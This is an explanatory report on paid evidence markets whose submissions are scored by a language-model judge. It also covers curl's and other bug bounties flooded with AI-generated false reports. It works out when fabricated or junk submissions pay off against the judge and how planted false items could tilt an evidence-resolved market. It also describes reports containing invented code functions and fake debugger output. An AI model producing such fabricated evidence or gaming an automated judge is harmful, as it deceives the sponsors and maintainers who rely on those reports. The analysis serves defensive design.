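# Fabricated and duplicated evidence in paid information markets: the attack and the defences

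## How a market can pay for evidence

A paid information market pays people for information they submit. Examples include prediction markets, data markets and bug bounties, which are rewards that software companies offer to outsiders who report security flaws. Most prediction markets pay participants only for forecasting correctly. An evidence market is a recently proposed type of prediction market that also pays for the material behind a forecast, such as a document or a test result, and its operator may use that material to decide the answer. Paying for evidence gives people a reason to share what they know, but it gives them as much reason to submit material that is irrelevant, copied or made up. How much they can gain by doing so depends on the payment rule.

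### What an ordinary prediction market leaves out

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on an event, and the price of a contract serves as a probability. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the example of a "yes" contract that costs 40 cents, implying a 40% chance, and pays $1 if the event happens. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract, and when such traders buy, they push the price up. Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) reports $53 billion of trading in July 2026 on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading exchanges. Sports made up about 79% of that (own calculation from the category figures).

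A price leaves out the reasons behind it, which makes it less accurate. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss to overlapping sources. Suppose two analysts start from even odds and each arrives at 70%. If they relied on separate evidence, their combined forecast should be about 84%. If both read the same report, it should stay at 70% (own arithmetic, by Bayes' rule). Someone combining the forecasts needs to know the analysts' reasons to tell which case applies.

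Srinivasan and colleagues propose a way to pay for those reasons. Experts report one after another, each giving a probability and an explanation to a supervisor, who then updates a forecast. Each expert's pay depends on how much the forecast improves. Since writing an explanation takes effort and a bare number could earn the same, the supervisor has to commit in advance to ignoring any report without an explanation. With that commitment, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no expert gains by departing from it while the others keep to it. The explanation is required but not priced separately, so an expert who has useful material but doesn't want to forecast cannot sell it.

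Ordinary prediction markets also need an event that settles the question by a known date. Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves* lists questions that have no such event: whether a policy worked, whether a scientific result will replicate, or which of two tools suits a particular job. For these questions, somebody has to assemble the answer. Gensyn is a company that runs its own blockchain-based market, and the post accompanies the June 2026 paper that introduced evidence markets.

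The post also attributes the dominance of sports to the design of the exchanges, which it says reward betting and fast trading over expertise. Design is at most part of the explanation, because what an exchange lists evidently matters too. In October and November 2024, around the US presidential election and before Kalshi offered sports contracts, politics made up 90% of Kalshi's volume, according to Pew Research Center.

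### The logarithmic market scoring rule

The evidence market modifies an older payment rule, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Most large exchanges use an order book, where a trade goes through only when somebody takes the other side. Under the LMSR, a funded program called an automated market maker always quotes a price, so a market with few traders can still function.

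In the simplest version traders arrive one at a time, and each replaces the market's current probabilities with new ones. Once the outcome is known, the operator pays each trader

payment = β log(new probability of the realised outcome) − β log(previous probability of the realised outcome).

The liquidity parameter β scales every payment. All logarithms are natural. A negative result means the trader owes money.

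For example, with β = 100, a yes-or-no question opens at 50% and Ana raises "yes" to 80%. If the answer is yes, she receives 100 × log(0.8/0.5), or 47.00. If it is no, she owes 91.63, because she cut the probability of "no" from 50% to 20%. Ben then raises "yes" from 80% to 90%, which earns him 11.78 if the answer is yes (own arithmetic).

Ana does best by reporting what she believes. Her predecessor's report fixes the second term of the formula, so she controls only the first, and its expected value is highest when she reports her true belief. If she believes 80% and reports 80%, she expects to gain 19.27. If she exaggerates to 90%, she expects only 14.83, because the penalty for being wrong grows faster than the reward for being right (own arithmetic).

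The rule also caps what the operator can lose. If the answer is yes, Ana and Ben together receive 58.78, which is exactly 100 × log(0.9/0.5). Ana's 80% has dropped out of the sum: it enters with a plus sign in her payment and a minus sign in Ben's. The same cancellation happens however many traders take part, and what remains is

operator's total loss = β log(final probability) − β log(opening probability),

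both for the outcome that occurred. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, derives the same identity. A probability cannot exceed 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the first term is at most zero. If the market opens with n equally likely outcomes, each starts at 1/n and the second term contributes β log n. The operator can therefore lose no more than β log n, which is 69.31 for two outcomes and 138.63 for four when β = 100 (own arithmetic).

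This bound depends on equal opening odds. An operator who opened a two-outcome market at 10% and 90% could lose up to 230.26 if the unlikely outcome occurred (own arithmetic). *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* states the bound for a market that starts with no shares sold, and therefore at equal odds.

The choice of β is a budget decision. A larger β means bigger payments and makes prices harder to move, as Gensyn's *LMSR (Logarithmic Market Scoring Rule)* explains. That post described Delphi, the company's own market, as an LMSR market, but Gensyn's *Building Delphi* reports that Delphi uses a dynamic pari-mutuel rule instead, which funds payouts entirely from the pool, because whoever funds an LMSR often loses money. The evidence market keeps the LMSR and accepts that it needs a subsidy. This makes sense for a sponsor who will pay for an answer, but much less for an exchange that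 hopes to profit from trading.

### Adding a payment for evidence

The change to the rule is small. The operator keeps a running score, R, for the quality of all the evidence accepted so far. Useful submissions raise R, and no submission lowers it. The liquidity parameter stops being a constant and falls as R rises. A trader who submits a forecast and evidence together receives

payment = new β × log(new probability) − old β × log(previous probability),

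again for the outcome that occurred. A trader who brings no evidence leaves β alone and gets the ordinary LMSR payment.

A contributor can earn money when β falls because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. At a probability of 50% and β = 100, the score in the second term of the formula is −69.31. If new evidence lowers β to 95 and the probability stays the same, the score becomes −65.85. The contributor receives the difference, 3.47 (own arithmetic).

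For a trader who reports honestly, the expected payment splits into two parts:

expected payment = old β × D + (old β − new β) × H.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the previous ones. It is the average of log(new probability / previous probability) across the outcomes, weighted by the new probabilities. D is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. H is the entropy of the new probabilities, which measures how uncertain they are. It is the average of −log(new probability), with the same weights. With two outcomes, H is 0.693 at 50/50, 0.325 at 90/10 and zero when one outcome is certain.

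The split comes from writing the new β as the old β minus the amount it fell. The terms containing the old β form the D term, and the H term is H multiplied by the fall in β. The D term is the payment for changing the forecast, and the H term is the payment for bringing evidence.

Suppose Ana brings evidence that lowers β from 100 to 95 as she moves the market from 50% to 80%. Her expected payment is 19.27 for the forecast plus 2.50 for the evidence. If she brings the same evidence but leaves the market at 50/50, she earns 5 × 0.693, or 3.47, for it whichever outcome occurs. At 90/10 she earns 0.53 for it if the favourite wins and 11.51 if it loses, an average of 1.63 for someone who accepts the market's odds (all own arithmetic). Equal improvements in R can lower β by different amounts, depending on the curve the operator has chosen, but for a given fall in β the expected payment for evidence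 is highest when the market is most uncertain.

A contributor who submits evidence without changing the forecast has made no bet. Her payment is the fall in β multiplied by −log(probability). Neither factor can be negative, so she cannot lose money under the payment rule, whatever the outcome. Gensyn gives the example of a litigator who has never placed a bet. The market is on whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 is better at reviewing indemnification clauses in contracts. She submits one clause that GPT-5 misreads and Claude reads correctly, takes her payment from the sponsor's deposit, and leaves without holding a position. The paper treats evidence as free to acquire, so it does not count the hours spent looking for such a clause.

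The sponsor's maximum loss is still the starting β times log n, because the payments still cancel in sequence. Payments for evidence and forecasts therefore come from the same budget. If a two-outcome market stayed at 50/50 while accepted evidence drove β from 100 almost to zero, contributors would collect nearly all of the 69.31 that the sponsor could lose, leaving almost nothing for later forecasters (own arithmetic).

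Traders on real exchanges buy shares; they do not type in probabilities. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) sets out how to translate a scoring rule into a cost function, a formula that gives the total charged for all shares sold so far. For the LMSR, with s standing for the number of shares sold in each outcome, it is

cost = β log(sum over outcomes of exp(s/β)).

A buyer pays the increase in this cost. The evidence market uses the same formula with the falling β. Lowering β lowers the cost, so a contributor receives a rebate. The paper proves that this version gives a trader the same expected profit as the scoring rule for the same changes in probabilities and β.

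An evidence-only submission works slightly differently in the two versions. With the scoring rule, the contributor leaves the odds unchanged. In the share version, the same number of shares implies more extreme odds when β falls, so the price moves even though she bought nothing. At 90/10, a fall in β from 100 to 95 moves the favourite to about 91% and earns her a fixed rebate of 1.57 (own arithmetic). At 50/50, the price does not change and the rebate is again 3.47.

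### Two ways to settle the question

Under external resolution, an outside event such as an election result or a published statistic settles the market. Evidence then affects how much the operator pays and how well others can forecast, but not who wins. Someone still has to rule on what happened, and the ruling can be contentious. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, which drew over $240 million in trading. A vote of token-holders overturned an initial "yes".

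Resolution by evidence needs no outside event. In the paper's running example, the market is on which of several language models is better at a task. Each item of evidence is a question with its correct answer, and the operator runs every model on it and records which ones get it right. An item's score is the number of models that fail divided by the number that succeed, or zero if none succeeds. With four models, a question that only one answers correctly scores 3, an even split scores 1, and a question that all four answer correctly scores 0. R is the sum of these scores. Contributors earn the most by finding questions that separate the models, which is also what someone choosing between them needs.

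When enough items have come in, the operator draws the winning model in a lottery weighted towards the models that the evidence favours, and shareholders receive payouts based on the result. According to Gensyn, the draw exists to determine payouts, while the sponsor reads the actual verdict from the collected questions. Others can reuse those questions afterwards as a test.

Model comparison is an unusually straightforward case because little is left to interpret once the operator has run the models on an item. With a collection of replication studies or policy evaluations, someone still has to judge what the results show together.

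Even people who hold only genuine evidence may be tempted to withhold some of it, depending on how the market resolves. Under external resolution, withholding an item cannot change the outcome and forfeits the payment for it, so traders do best to submit everything. Under resolution by evidence, a trader who has bought shares in one model would rather not submit the questions that model fails. The paper's remedy is to flatten the lottery, so that any one person's evidence has less effect on the odds. The operator can make the gain from withholding as small as desired, but the evidence as a whole then has less effect on the draw too. How much one trader can shift the odds depends on how many items they hold relative to the total the market will collect.

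### Which results need genuine evidence

The paper's goal was a market that rewards honest forecasts and full disclosure, can settle with or without an outside event, and costs its sponsor a bounded amount. Its proofs on disclosure address only the withholding of evidence. They compare submitting all the evidence a trader holds with submitting part of it, and do not cover submitting invented evidence.

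So the result that full disclosure pays best does not protect against fabrication. If anything, it encourages fabrication, because more accepted evidence lowers β and raises the payment, whether the evidence is true or false. The limit on how far a trader can shift the settlement odds is also weak against fabrication, because it depends on the trader's share of the evidence, and a trader who invents items can increase that share as far as the screening allows.

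Two guarantees hold even when the evidence is fake. The sponsor's loss stays capped as long as β remains positive and never rises above its starting value, so fakes can waste the sponsor's budget but not increase it. Honest forecasting also remains a trader's best policy once they have decided what to submit. This second guarantee offers less protection when the market is resolved by evidence, because traders are then forecasting how the market itself will settle. A trader who plants false items and predicts that they will tilt the result can still be forecasting honestly.

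The rest of the design depends on R, the quality score. The paper assumes that R accurately measures how informative a submission is, and that anything irrelevant, false or already in the record adds nothing to the score. It proposes using a language model as the judge, with staked disputes as a check on the judge when the evidence decides the outcome, but it neither proves nor tests experimentally that this works. Under the basic rule, a rejected submission earns nothing and costs its sender nothing, although the paper suggests that a deposit might help. Gensyn calls distinguishing real evidence from fabricated evidence the hardest open problem in the design, and advises against using an evidence market where no judge can do this affordably.

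## Why payment attracts irrelevant, duplicated and fabricated submissions

An evidence market pays for increases in the quality score R, so anyone who can raise R with worthless material can collect money meant for useful evidence. The defence against this is the judge, the language model that accepts or rejects each submission.

### Three kinds of worthless evidence

Take the market on whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 is better at reviewing indemnification clauses. Three kinds of submission would add nothing to it:

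- Irrelevant evidence has no bearing on the question or on the alternatives. An example is a question about the capital of Peru.
- Duplicated evidence adds nothing to what the market already holds. Someone might copy an accepted clause and change the company names.
- Fabricated evidence has content that its sender knows to be false. Someone might submit a clause and give "the supplier is liable" as the correct answer, knowing that the clause says the opposite.

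The submission is fabricated because its answer is false. Making up the clause would be fine, since an invented question can still test something, as teachers' exam questions do. But in a market on whether a drug will pass its trial, an invented laboratory report is fabricated as a whole.

Withholding is a separate problem because the judge cannot inspect a genuine item that someone keeps back. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the design, deals with withholding through the payment rule and leaves worthless submissions to the judge.

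An honest mistake is harder to distinguish from a fabrication. A lawyer who misreads a clause may submit exactly the same text as a liar, and the judge can check that text against the clause but can't check what the sender knew. Hossain and colleagues therefore list "wrong" evidence among the things that should earn nothing, and they note that traders may submit dubious material "knowingly or not". The difference hardly matters if wrong evidence only goes unpaid, but it matters a great deal once the operator starts fining people for it, because the operator would then punish careless lawyers as well as liars.

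A true statement can also mislead, for example when someone submits a genuine early trial result without the later one that reversed it. A check for false statements would not catch this.

### When a worthless submission pays

The case for expecting junk (worthless submissions of any kind) rests on three premises: payment for evidence carries no risk, a rejected submission costs its sender nothing, and text is cheap to produce. If they all hold, a junk submission is profitable on average whenever

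chance of acceptance × payment if accepted > cost of producing it.

An accepted item that lowers β from 100 to 95 in a 50/50 market earns 3.47. If the unit is dollars and a piece of text costs one cent to generate, the sender breaks even when the judge accepts about one submission in 350. Sending junk would still be profitable if the judge rejected 99% of it. A thousand submissions would cost $10, and the ten accepted would earn $34.66 in total if each lowered β by 5 (own arithmetic; the one-cent cost is an assumption).

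Honest contributors also need the expected payment to cover their costs, but their costs are higher. Someone who puts $20 worth of work into an item and has a 90% chance of acceptance needs a payment of at least $22.22. At that payment, junk that costs one cent to produce breaks even if one in 2,222 submissions is accepted (own arithmetic). Raising the payment enough to attract real work therefore makes junk more attractive too, unless the judge also gets better at rejecting it.

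How well do the premises hold up?

Someone who submits evidence without changing the forecast cannot lose money, and takes on risk only by also taking a position. Trading before and after the submission doesn't increase the sender's total either. Suppose junk lowers β from 100 to 50 in a 90/10 market and the favourite goes on to win. A sender who submits it at those odds earns 5.27. A sender who first pushes the odds to 50/50 earns 34.66 for the junk, but loses 58.78 on that first trade and recovers only 29.39 by restoring the odds afterwards, because β is lower by then. The total is again 5.27, and the two routes also give equal totals if the favourite loses (own arithmetic).

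Rejection is free for the sender in the basic model, though a deposit would change the break-even point. The operator still has to run the judge on every submission, and Hossain and colleagues expect transaction fees to cover this. If the operator charges those fees only on share purchases, honest traders pay for screening junk submissions.

Worthless submissions awaiting judgment can also tie up other people's money. The proposed market lets trading continue before evidence is judged by charging each buyer the highest price that the unjudged evidence could justify and refunding the difference later. In a 50/50 market with β = 100, a hundred "yes" shares cost 62.01. If the unjudged evidence could lower β to 50, the buyer must pay 71.69 up front and gets 9.68 back when the judge has rejected all of it (own arithmetic). The buyer pays the right price in the end, but a large number of submissions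 raises the upfront payment even if none of them earns anything.

An operator could close the accounts of people who keep sending junk. This would hurt someone with an established account much more than someone with multiple identities.

The premise that text is cheap to generate needs the most qualification. Hossain and colleagues give no figure for this cost, and they acknowledge that informative evidence often takes effort and that their model should eventually include this. A language model can write a plausible paragraph for very little money, but a paragraph with a real chance of earning a payment may cost more.

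In a comparison of models, for example, random junk usually earns nothing even if the judge accepts it. A question scores zero if every model answers it correctly, or if its declared answer is false and no model gives it. To earn anything, a fabricator has to run the models, find a question on which they disagree, and declare one of the wrong answers correct, which takes some computing time but little expertise. A false answer that only one model gives earns the maximum score. An honest contributor also has to find a disagreement, but must know which model is right. Fabrication therefore costs more than the one-cent example suggests, but still less than honest work on the same task.

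### What accepted junk costs the operator

Suppose the market opens at 50/50 with β = 100, nobody changes the forecast, and the judge keeps accepting junk. Each accepted item earns 0.693 times the amount by which it lowers β. The total payout depends only on how far β has fallen, so splitting the junk across more items or accounts doesn't increase it. The table shows how much the senders collect as β falls, and how much the market then offers honest participants (own arithmetic).

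| β after the junk | Junk senders' total | Expected pay for an honest forecast that moves 50% to 80% | Pay for honest evidence that lowers β by a further 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 19.27 | 3.47 |
| 50 | 34.66 | 9.64 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 62.38 | 1.93 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 68.62 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The senders' total approaches 69.31, the operator's maximum loss. The loss bound survives the attack, but the operator gets much less for the money. Across the whole market,

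operator's total loss = final β × log(final probability) − starting β × log(opening probability),

for the outcome that occurred. The loss reaches its maximum when the first term is zero. In an ordinary LMSR market β is fixed, so this happens only if traders end up certain of the correct answer. The operator has spent the whole budget and has an excellent forecast. In an evidence market, the first term also vanishes if β falls to zero. The operator can then spend the same 69.31 and still have a market that says 50/50.

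A partial remedy is to choose a curve on which β levels off well above zero. The proofs require β to be positive and to fall as R rises, and a curve that approaches 40 without reaching it meets both conditions. Junk submissions could then collect at most 41.59 in a 50/50 market, leaving at least 27.73 for forecasters (own arithmetic). But the same limit would apply to honest evidence, so the operator would give up some of the payment that distinguishes an evidence market.

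The 69.31 cap on what the junk senders can collect applies only while the odds stay at 50/50. If honest forecasters have moved the market to 90/10, draining β from 100 to almost zero earns the senders about 10.54 if the favourite wins and 230.26 if it loses. In the second case the operator still loses only 69.31, and the other 160.94 comes from the forecasters who backed the favourite (own arithmetic). They would have owed that money without the junk too, but it would have reduced what the operator had to pay.

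In the share version, junk can also distort the forecast, because a fall in β makes uneven odds more extreme. If accepted junk halves β from 100 to 50 in a 90/10 market, the favourite's price rises to 98.8% (own arithmetic), and anyone consulting the market would think the question nearly settled. A trader who thinks 90% was right can profit by moving the price back, so the distortion should not last in a busy market. It might last in a quiet one, particularly because a lower β also reduces the pay for correcting it.

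Under external resolution, the harm is limited to what Hossain and colleagues describe as wasted money and a polluted record. The polluted record is a loss for a sponsor who wanted to know why traders believe what they do, because someone has to sort the useful items from the rest.

Under resolution by evidence, accepted junk also helps to decide the answer. A sender who owns shares in one model can be paid for a false item and then gain again when the item tilts the result. The break-even condition becomes

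chance of acceptance × (payment + expected gain on the shares) > cost of producing it.

The gain on the shares can make an item worth submitting even when the payment for evidence is zero.

Even junk that favours neither side can distort the result, because the market closes once it has collected a fixed number of items. Suppose the limit is 100, and on genuine questions one model is right 70% of the time and the other 50%. If 20 of the 100 items are irrelevant questions that both models answer correctly, the scores become 76% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 (own arithmetic), and the lottery that settles the market becomes less likely to pick the better model. Those 20 questions earn nothing under the proposed quality score, but they count towards the limit if the judge admits them.

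### Older schemes that paid for each item

In 1902, the French colonial administration in Hanoi was trying to reduce the number of rats, which people had come to associate with plague. According to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, it offered residents one cent per rat and accepted a tail as proof. Officials then began to notice live rats without tails, because rat catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals to breed. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) treats the Hanoi story as true because the historian Michael Vann found it in French colonial archives. The

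 column found no evidence for the standard story about this kind of incentive, in which a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi supposedly led residents to farm them.

The surviving records are incomplete, so the scale of the trick is unclear. The tails were genuine, so the case is an imperfect match for fabricated evidence. The tail is more like the score R, because each stands in for something the payer wants and can't easily measure. People supplied tails without reducing the number of rats.

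Rewards for convicting criminals in eighteenth-century England come closer, since people were selling testimony. Clayton and Shoemaker (2022) studied records of 2,251 such rewards in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*. From 1692, Parliament offered £40 to whoever caught a highway robber and prosecuted him to conviction. From 1720 until 1752, with some gaps, royal proclamations added £100 for robberies in and around London. The combined £140 was more than three times what an artisan family spent in a year, although a median of seven people shared each reward. At the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, about 95% of full convictions for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking led to the £40 reward.

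The rewards brought more cases to court. Clayton and Shoemaker found that over two-thirds more people stood trial for highway robbery at the Old Bailey while the £100 rewards were on offer than in comparable periods without them. They acknowledge that some of the increase may reflect more robberies, because the government offered the rewards when it believed that robbery was rising. Much of the rest may have come from victims prosecuting real crimes that they would otherwise have let go, as the government wanted.

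Some of the evidence given for rewards was fabricated. Jonathan Wild, who made a business of catching thieves and returning stolen goods, staged crimes and had innocent men convicted for the rewards. So did a gang led by Stephen McDaniel. The blog carolineld (2009) quotes a 1756 report on the conviction of McDaniel and three others for conspiring to have two youths rob one of the gang at Deptford. Physical evidence of a robbery would not have exposed that scheme, because a staged robbery did take place. John Waller used a simpler method. Between 1730 and 1732, he repeatedly accused innocent men of robbing him on the highway. Many jurors and judges distrusted him. Several of his cases ended in acquittal, and doubts about his evidence saved all but one of the men sentenced to death.

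Historians disagree about how common this was. Clayton and Shoemaker found little evidence of widespread corruption outside the Wild and McDaniel scandals. In the court sessions with surviving records from 1728 to 1733, 91.5% of the people who received a reward did so in only one session, which doesn't look like a trade in false convictions. The historian Ruth Paley, whose work they discuss, considers corruption endemic among the men who caught thieves for a living. Clayton and Shoemaker reply that nobody can estimate how many of these men were corrupt.

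On this evidence, paying per conviction produced many more reports and led a small number of people to fabricate them. The number is unlikely to be as small in an evidence market, where submitting text under the basic rules involves no comparable effort or risk. A false accuser had to find a suspect, appear in court and persuade a jury, and he risked severe punishment if caught. Wild was hanged in 1725. Bug bounties are a closer comparison because they also pay for written reports.

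The rewards also affected how people treated honest testimony. By the 1780s, defence lawyers at the Old Bailey were asking witnesses about their "blood money". Parliament ended the automatic rewards in 1818 over concerns that they encouraged perjury and made juries reluctant to convict. Readers of an evidence market could likewise begin to discount genuine items if they learn that some of the accepted ones are fake.

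## False reports in bug bounties and other paid reporting schemes

Bug bounties paid strangers for written reports long before anyone proposed an evidence market, and cheap language models have since put them under severe strain. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has blogged throughout this period about the reports it receives.

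### The rise and end of curl's bounty

curl began paying for reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, as Brockmeier (2026) notes in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg. When he announced the end of the programme in January 2026, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 each (own arithmetic). He was proud of that result.

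In the early years, just over 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities. Quality began to slip in the second half of 2024, and in 2025 the confirmed share dropped below 5% while the number of reports more than doubled. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, classed about 20% of that year's submissions as "AI slop", meaning worthless reports that a language model had plainly written. About three-quarters were neither obvious slop nor real vulnerabilities (own arithmetic). He suspected that AI had misled many of the people who sent these too.

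A May 2025 report described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. It included a demonstration, set-up instructions and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. According to Brockmeier, the function named in the report did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report.

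A person or a model had made up that debugger output, and the reporter may not have known. Stenberg thought that many reporters believed they were helping, though he also saw a growing number arguing in bad faith. So an unknown share of the reports curl received were wrong but not fabricated in the strict sense, and the team had to do the same work on these as on fabricated ones.

The main expense was staff time. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for half an hour to three hours, or 1.5 to 12 hours of labour in total. When 5% of reports were valid, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability, compared with 10 to 80 hours when 15% were valid (own arithmetic). Even 30 hours costs more than the average reward if a security engineer's time is worth over $38 an hour.

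The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, paid the rewards, while curl's reviewers, most of whom had only a few spare hours a week for the work, checked the reports. Stenberg complained about the time this took, and hardly at all about money going to bugs that did not exist.

Assuming a report costs ten cents to generate, senders break even if one in 5,000 earns the smallest reward, $500 (own arithmetic).

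### What Stenberg tried first

In May 2025, Stenberg began asking every reporter whether they had used AI. Anyone who said yes could expect a string of follow-up questions, according to his statement on programmer Simon Willison's blog. Reporters could avoid this extra work by lying. Brockmeier reports that three or four answered honestly, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI.

The question would have been a poor filter even if reporters had answered truthfully. Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems he had found with AI-assisted tools. *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, by Willison, reproduces a post in which Stenberg called the findings "truly awesome" and said he had already made 22 fixes from them.

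He also began banning anyone who sent slop, on the first offence, but a banned user needed just one new account to return and could open it the next day. HackerOne's reputation scores had the same weakness. The platform lowers a user's score when a project closes their report as not applicable, which worries established researchers but doesn't matter to someone with a new account.

Public shaming worked a little better. curl published the invalid reports it received and ridiculed the worst of them, and Stenberg told his audience that this had some effect, but not enough. Presumably it deterred people who reported under a name they cared about.

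Readers kept suggesting an entry fee that would be refunded for a proper report. Stenberg rejected this because handling international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties on 31 January 2026. According to its revised policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

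### Reports after the payments stopped

At the same time, Stenberg moved curl's reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Because the two changes coincided, their effects are hard to separate. In his weekly email of 12 February, he wrote that submissions had fallen but slop had already turned up in the new inbox. GitHub's reporting system proved inadequate, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

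He feared that this might bring the slop back, but the reports improved. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI.

| Period | Rewards | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Starting level | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double | Below 5% |
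| February 2026 | No | Sharply down | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

The project had more reports to check despite the recovery in the last column. By May, it was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For every 100 reports in 2024, of which about 85 were not vulnerabilities, it was now receiving 400 to 500, of which about 340 to 425 were not (own arithmetic). Many of those still identified ordinary bugs. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, puts the share at about 43% of all reports for most of 2026, which leaves roughly two in five that identified nothing worth fixing (own arithmetic).

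In May, curl received eighteen reports within 24 hours, as many as it once received in two months, according to Stenberg's email of 18 May. The maintainers were so worn down that they refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while. The backlog he expected in August did not appear. He wrote on 8 August that the first week had brought seven reports, one of them a confirmed minor vulnerability. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious problems in public, so that outsiders can help assess them.

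curl still received some slop, and in mid-August Stenberg banned a reporter whom an AI tool had badly misled. But by November he was describing slop reports as practically gone since the spring. By then, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the paid programme had found in almost seven years.

### Bugcrowd and Nextcloud

Reports to some paid programmes were getting worse while curl's were improving. In March 2026, Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, said its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It said many of the new submissions contained little evidence, followed a template and had probably never been checked.

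Bugcrowd traced these reports to three groups. Some were novices running AI tools whose output they could not assess. Others ran automated pipelines that sent near-identical reports in bulk. The third group seems to have wanted Bugcrowd's verdicts rather than a reward. Bugcrowd linked a number of accounts to security firms that were apparently sending vague reports under multiple identities to collect these verdicts. The firms could use them to train their own AI systems to tell valid findings from invalid ones.

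It responded with permanent bans for organised bulk submission, possible 30-day suspensions after ten consecutive invalid reports, and identity checks for accounts with ten invalid reports. It also banned claiming common types of flaw the moment a programme opens without demonstrating any harm, a tactic that makes sense where only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. In May, Bugcrowd extended identity checks to everyone submitting to its managed bounty programmes and limited how many reports an account with a poor record could have awaiting review. Neither announcement includes figures on whether the measures worked.

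Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, had run a bug bounty since 2017. It stopped paying for reports submitted from 22 April 2026, according to Techzine. In its policy, Nextcloud blames a large number of illegitimate AI-generated reports, says the suspension is temporary, and promises to keep fixing valid bugs and crediting the people who report them. The company hoped to resume the bounty once it had better filters, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

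The Internet Bug Bounty program, which funded curl's old rewards, also paused. CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026) reports that the program had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012 when HackerOne, which administers it, stopped taking submissions while it considered how to handle open-source security better.

Other programmes kept paying. Computing puts Google's bounty payments at $17 million in 2025, more than double the figure four years earlier, and quotes HackerOne's chief executive on a recent rise in "higher quality" AI-assisted reports. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a bounty programme that pays a mid-six-figure sum each year for flaws in WordPress, the website software. The share of its reports whose senders declared some use of AI rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% the following spring.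 This share is self-reported, and curl's experience suggests that it could be too low. It also doesn't measure how many reports were valid.

### How far payment was to blame

curl stopped paying, and within weeks the slop had largely gone. It would be easy to credit the first for the second, but Stenberg himself doesn't. When someone asked on social media what curl had done to improve its reports, he replied, under his username bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". A model that makes fewer false claims will produce fewer false reports whether or not anybody pays for them.

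Two other facts suggest that payment was not the whole explanation. Before ending the programme, Stenberg obtained figures from HackerOne comparing curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. He still suspected that money was a large part of the reason, but he could not say why curl had suffered more than the others. A member of his audience also said that their project had never offered a bounty but had still seen a 600% increase in such reports.

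Better tools cannot explain everything either. People reporting to Bugcrowd and Nextcloud had access to the same models, but junk reports were still arriving there in March and April, while rewards were still on offer. This would be expected if rewards attract people who don't check their work. But the programmes differ in other ways. Anyone can download curl's source code and test a suspected flaw, whereas outsiders cannot see the code of many of Bugcrowd's clients, so a model's claims about curl are much easier to check.

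Stenberg also informally asked other maintainers whether their reports had changed as curl's had, and people from more than two dozen projects said yes. One was Ruby, which had been a paying project in HackerOne's comparison. Stenberg did not record which projects were paying at the time.

Payment probably made the slop worse, because it gave people a reason to send reports they had not verified, but curl's history cannot show by how much. To separate the effect of payment from that of the tools, curl would have had to restore the rewards after March, when the better models were already in use.

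It is clearer that curl kept receiving useful reports after it stopped paying for them. Some suppliers had other reasons to look for flaws. Aisle, a company with AI-powered tools for finding them, has accounted for 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, and Anthropic scans the project at its maintainers' request. Public credit also matters to individuals. Soon after the rewards ended, one reporter appealed to an outside body because curl had refused to list the reporter's finding as a vulnerability. A sponsor with an obscure question could not count on similar unpaid help, because curl is famous and finding a flaw in it now takes little effort.

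### What carries over to an evidence market

The recipient of a bug report can test its claims. If a reporter says that a certain input crashes the program, a maintainer can run the program on that input. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* therefore recommends that no human should review a report until it includes a reproducible demonstration or passes an automatic check. It also advises against rejecting reports merely because someone used AI, since AI detectors make too many mistakes and some of the best research now relies on AI.

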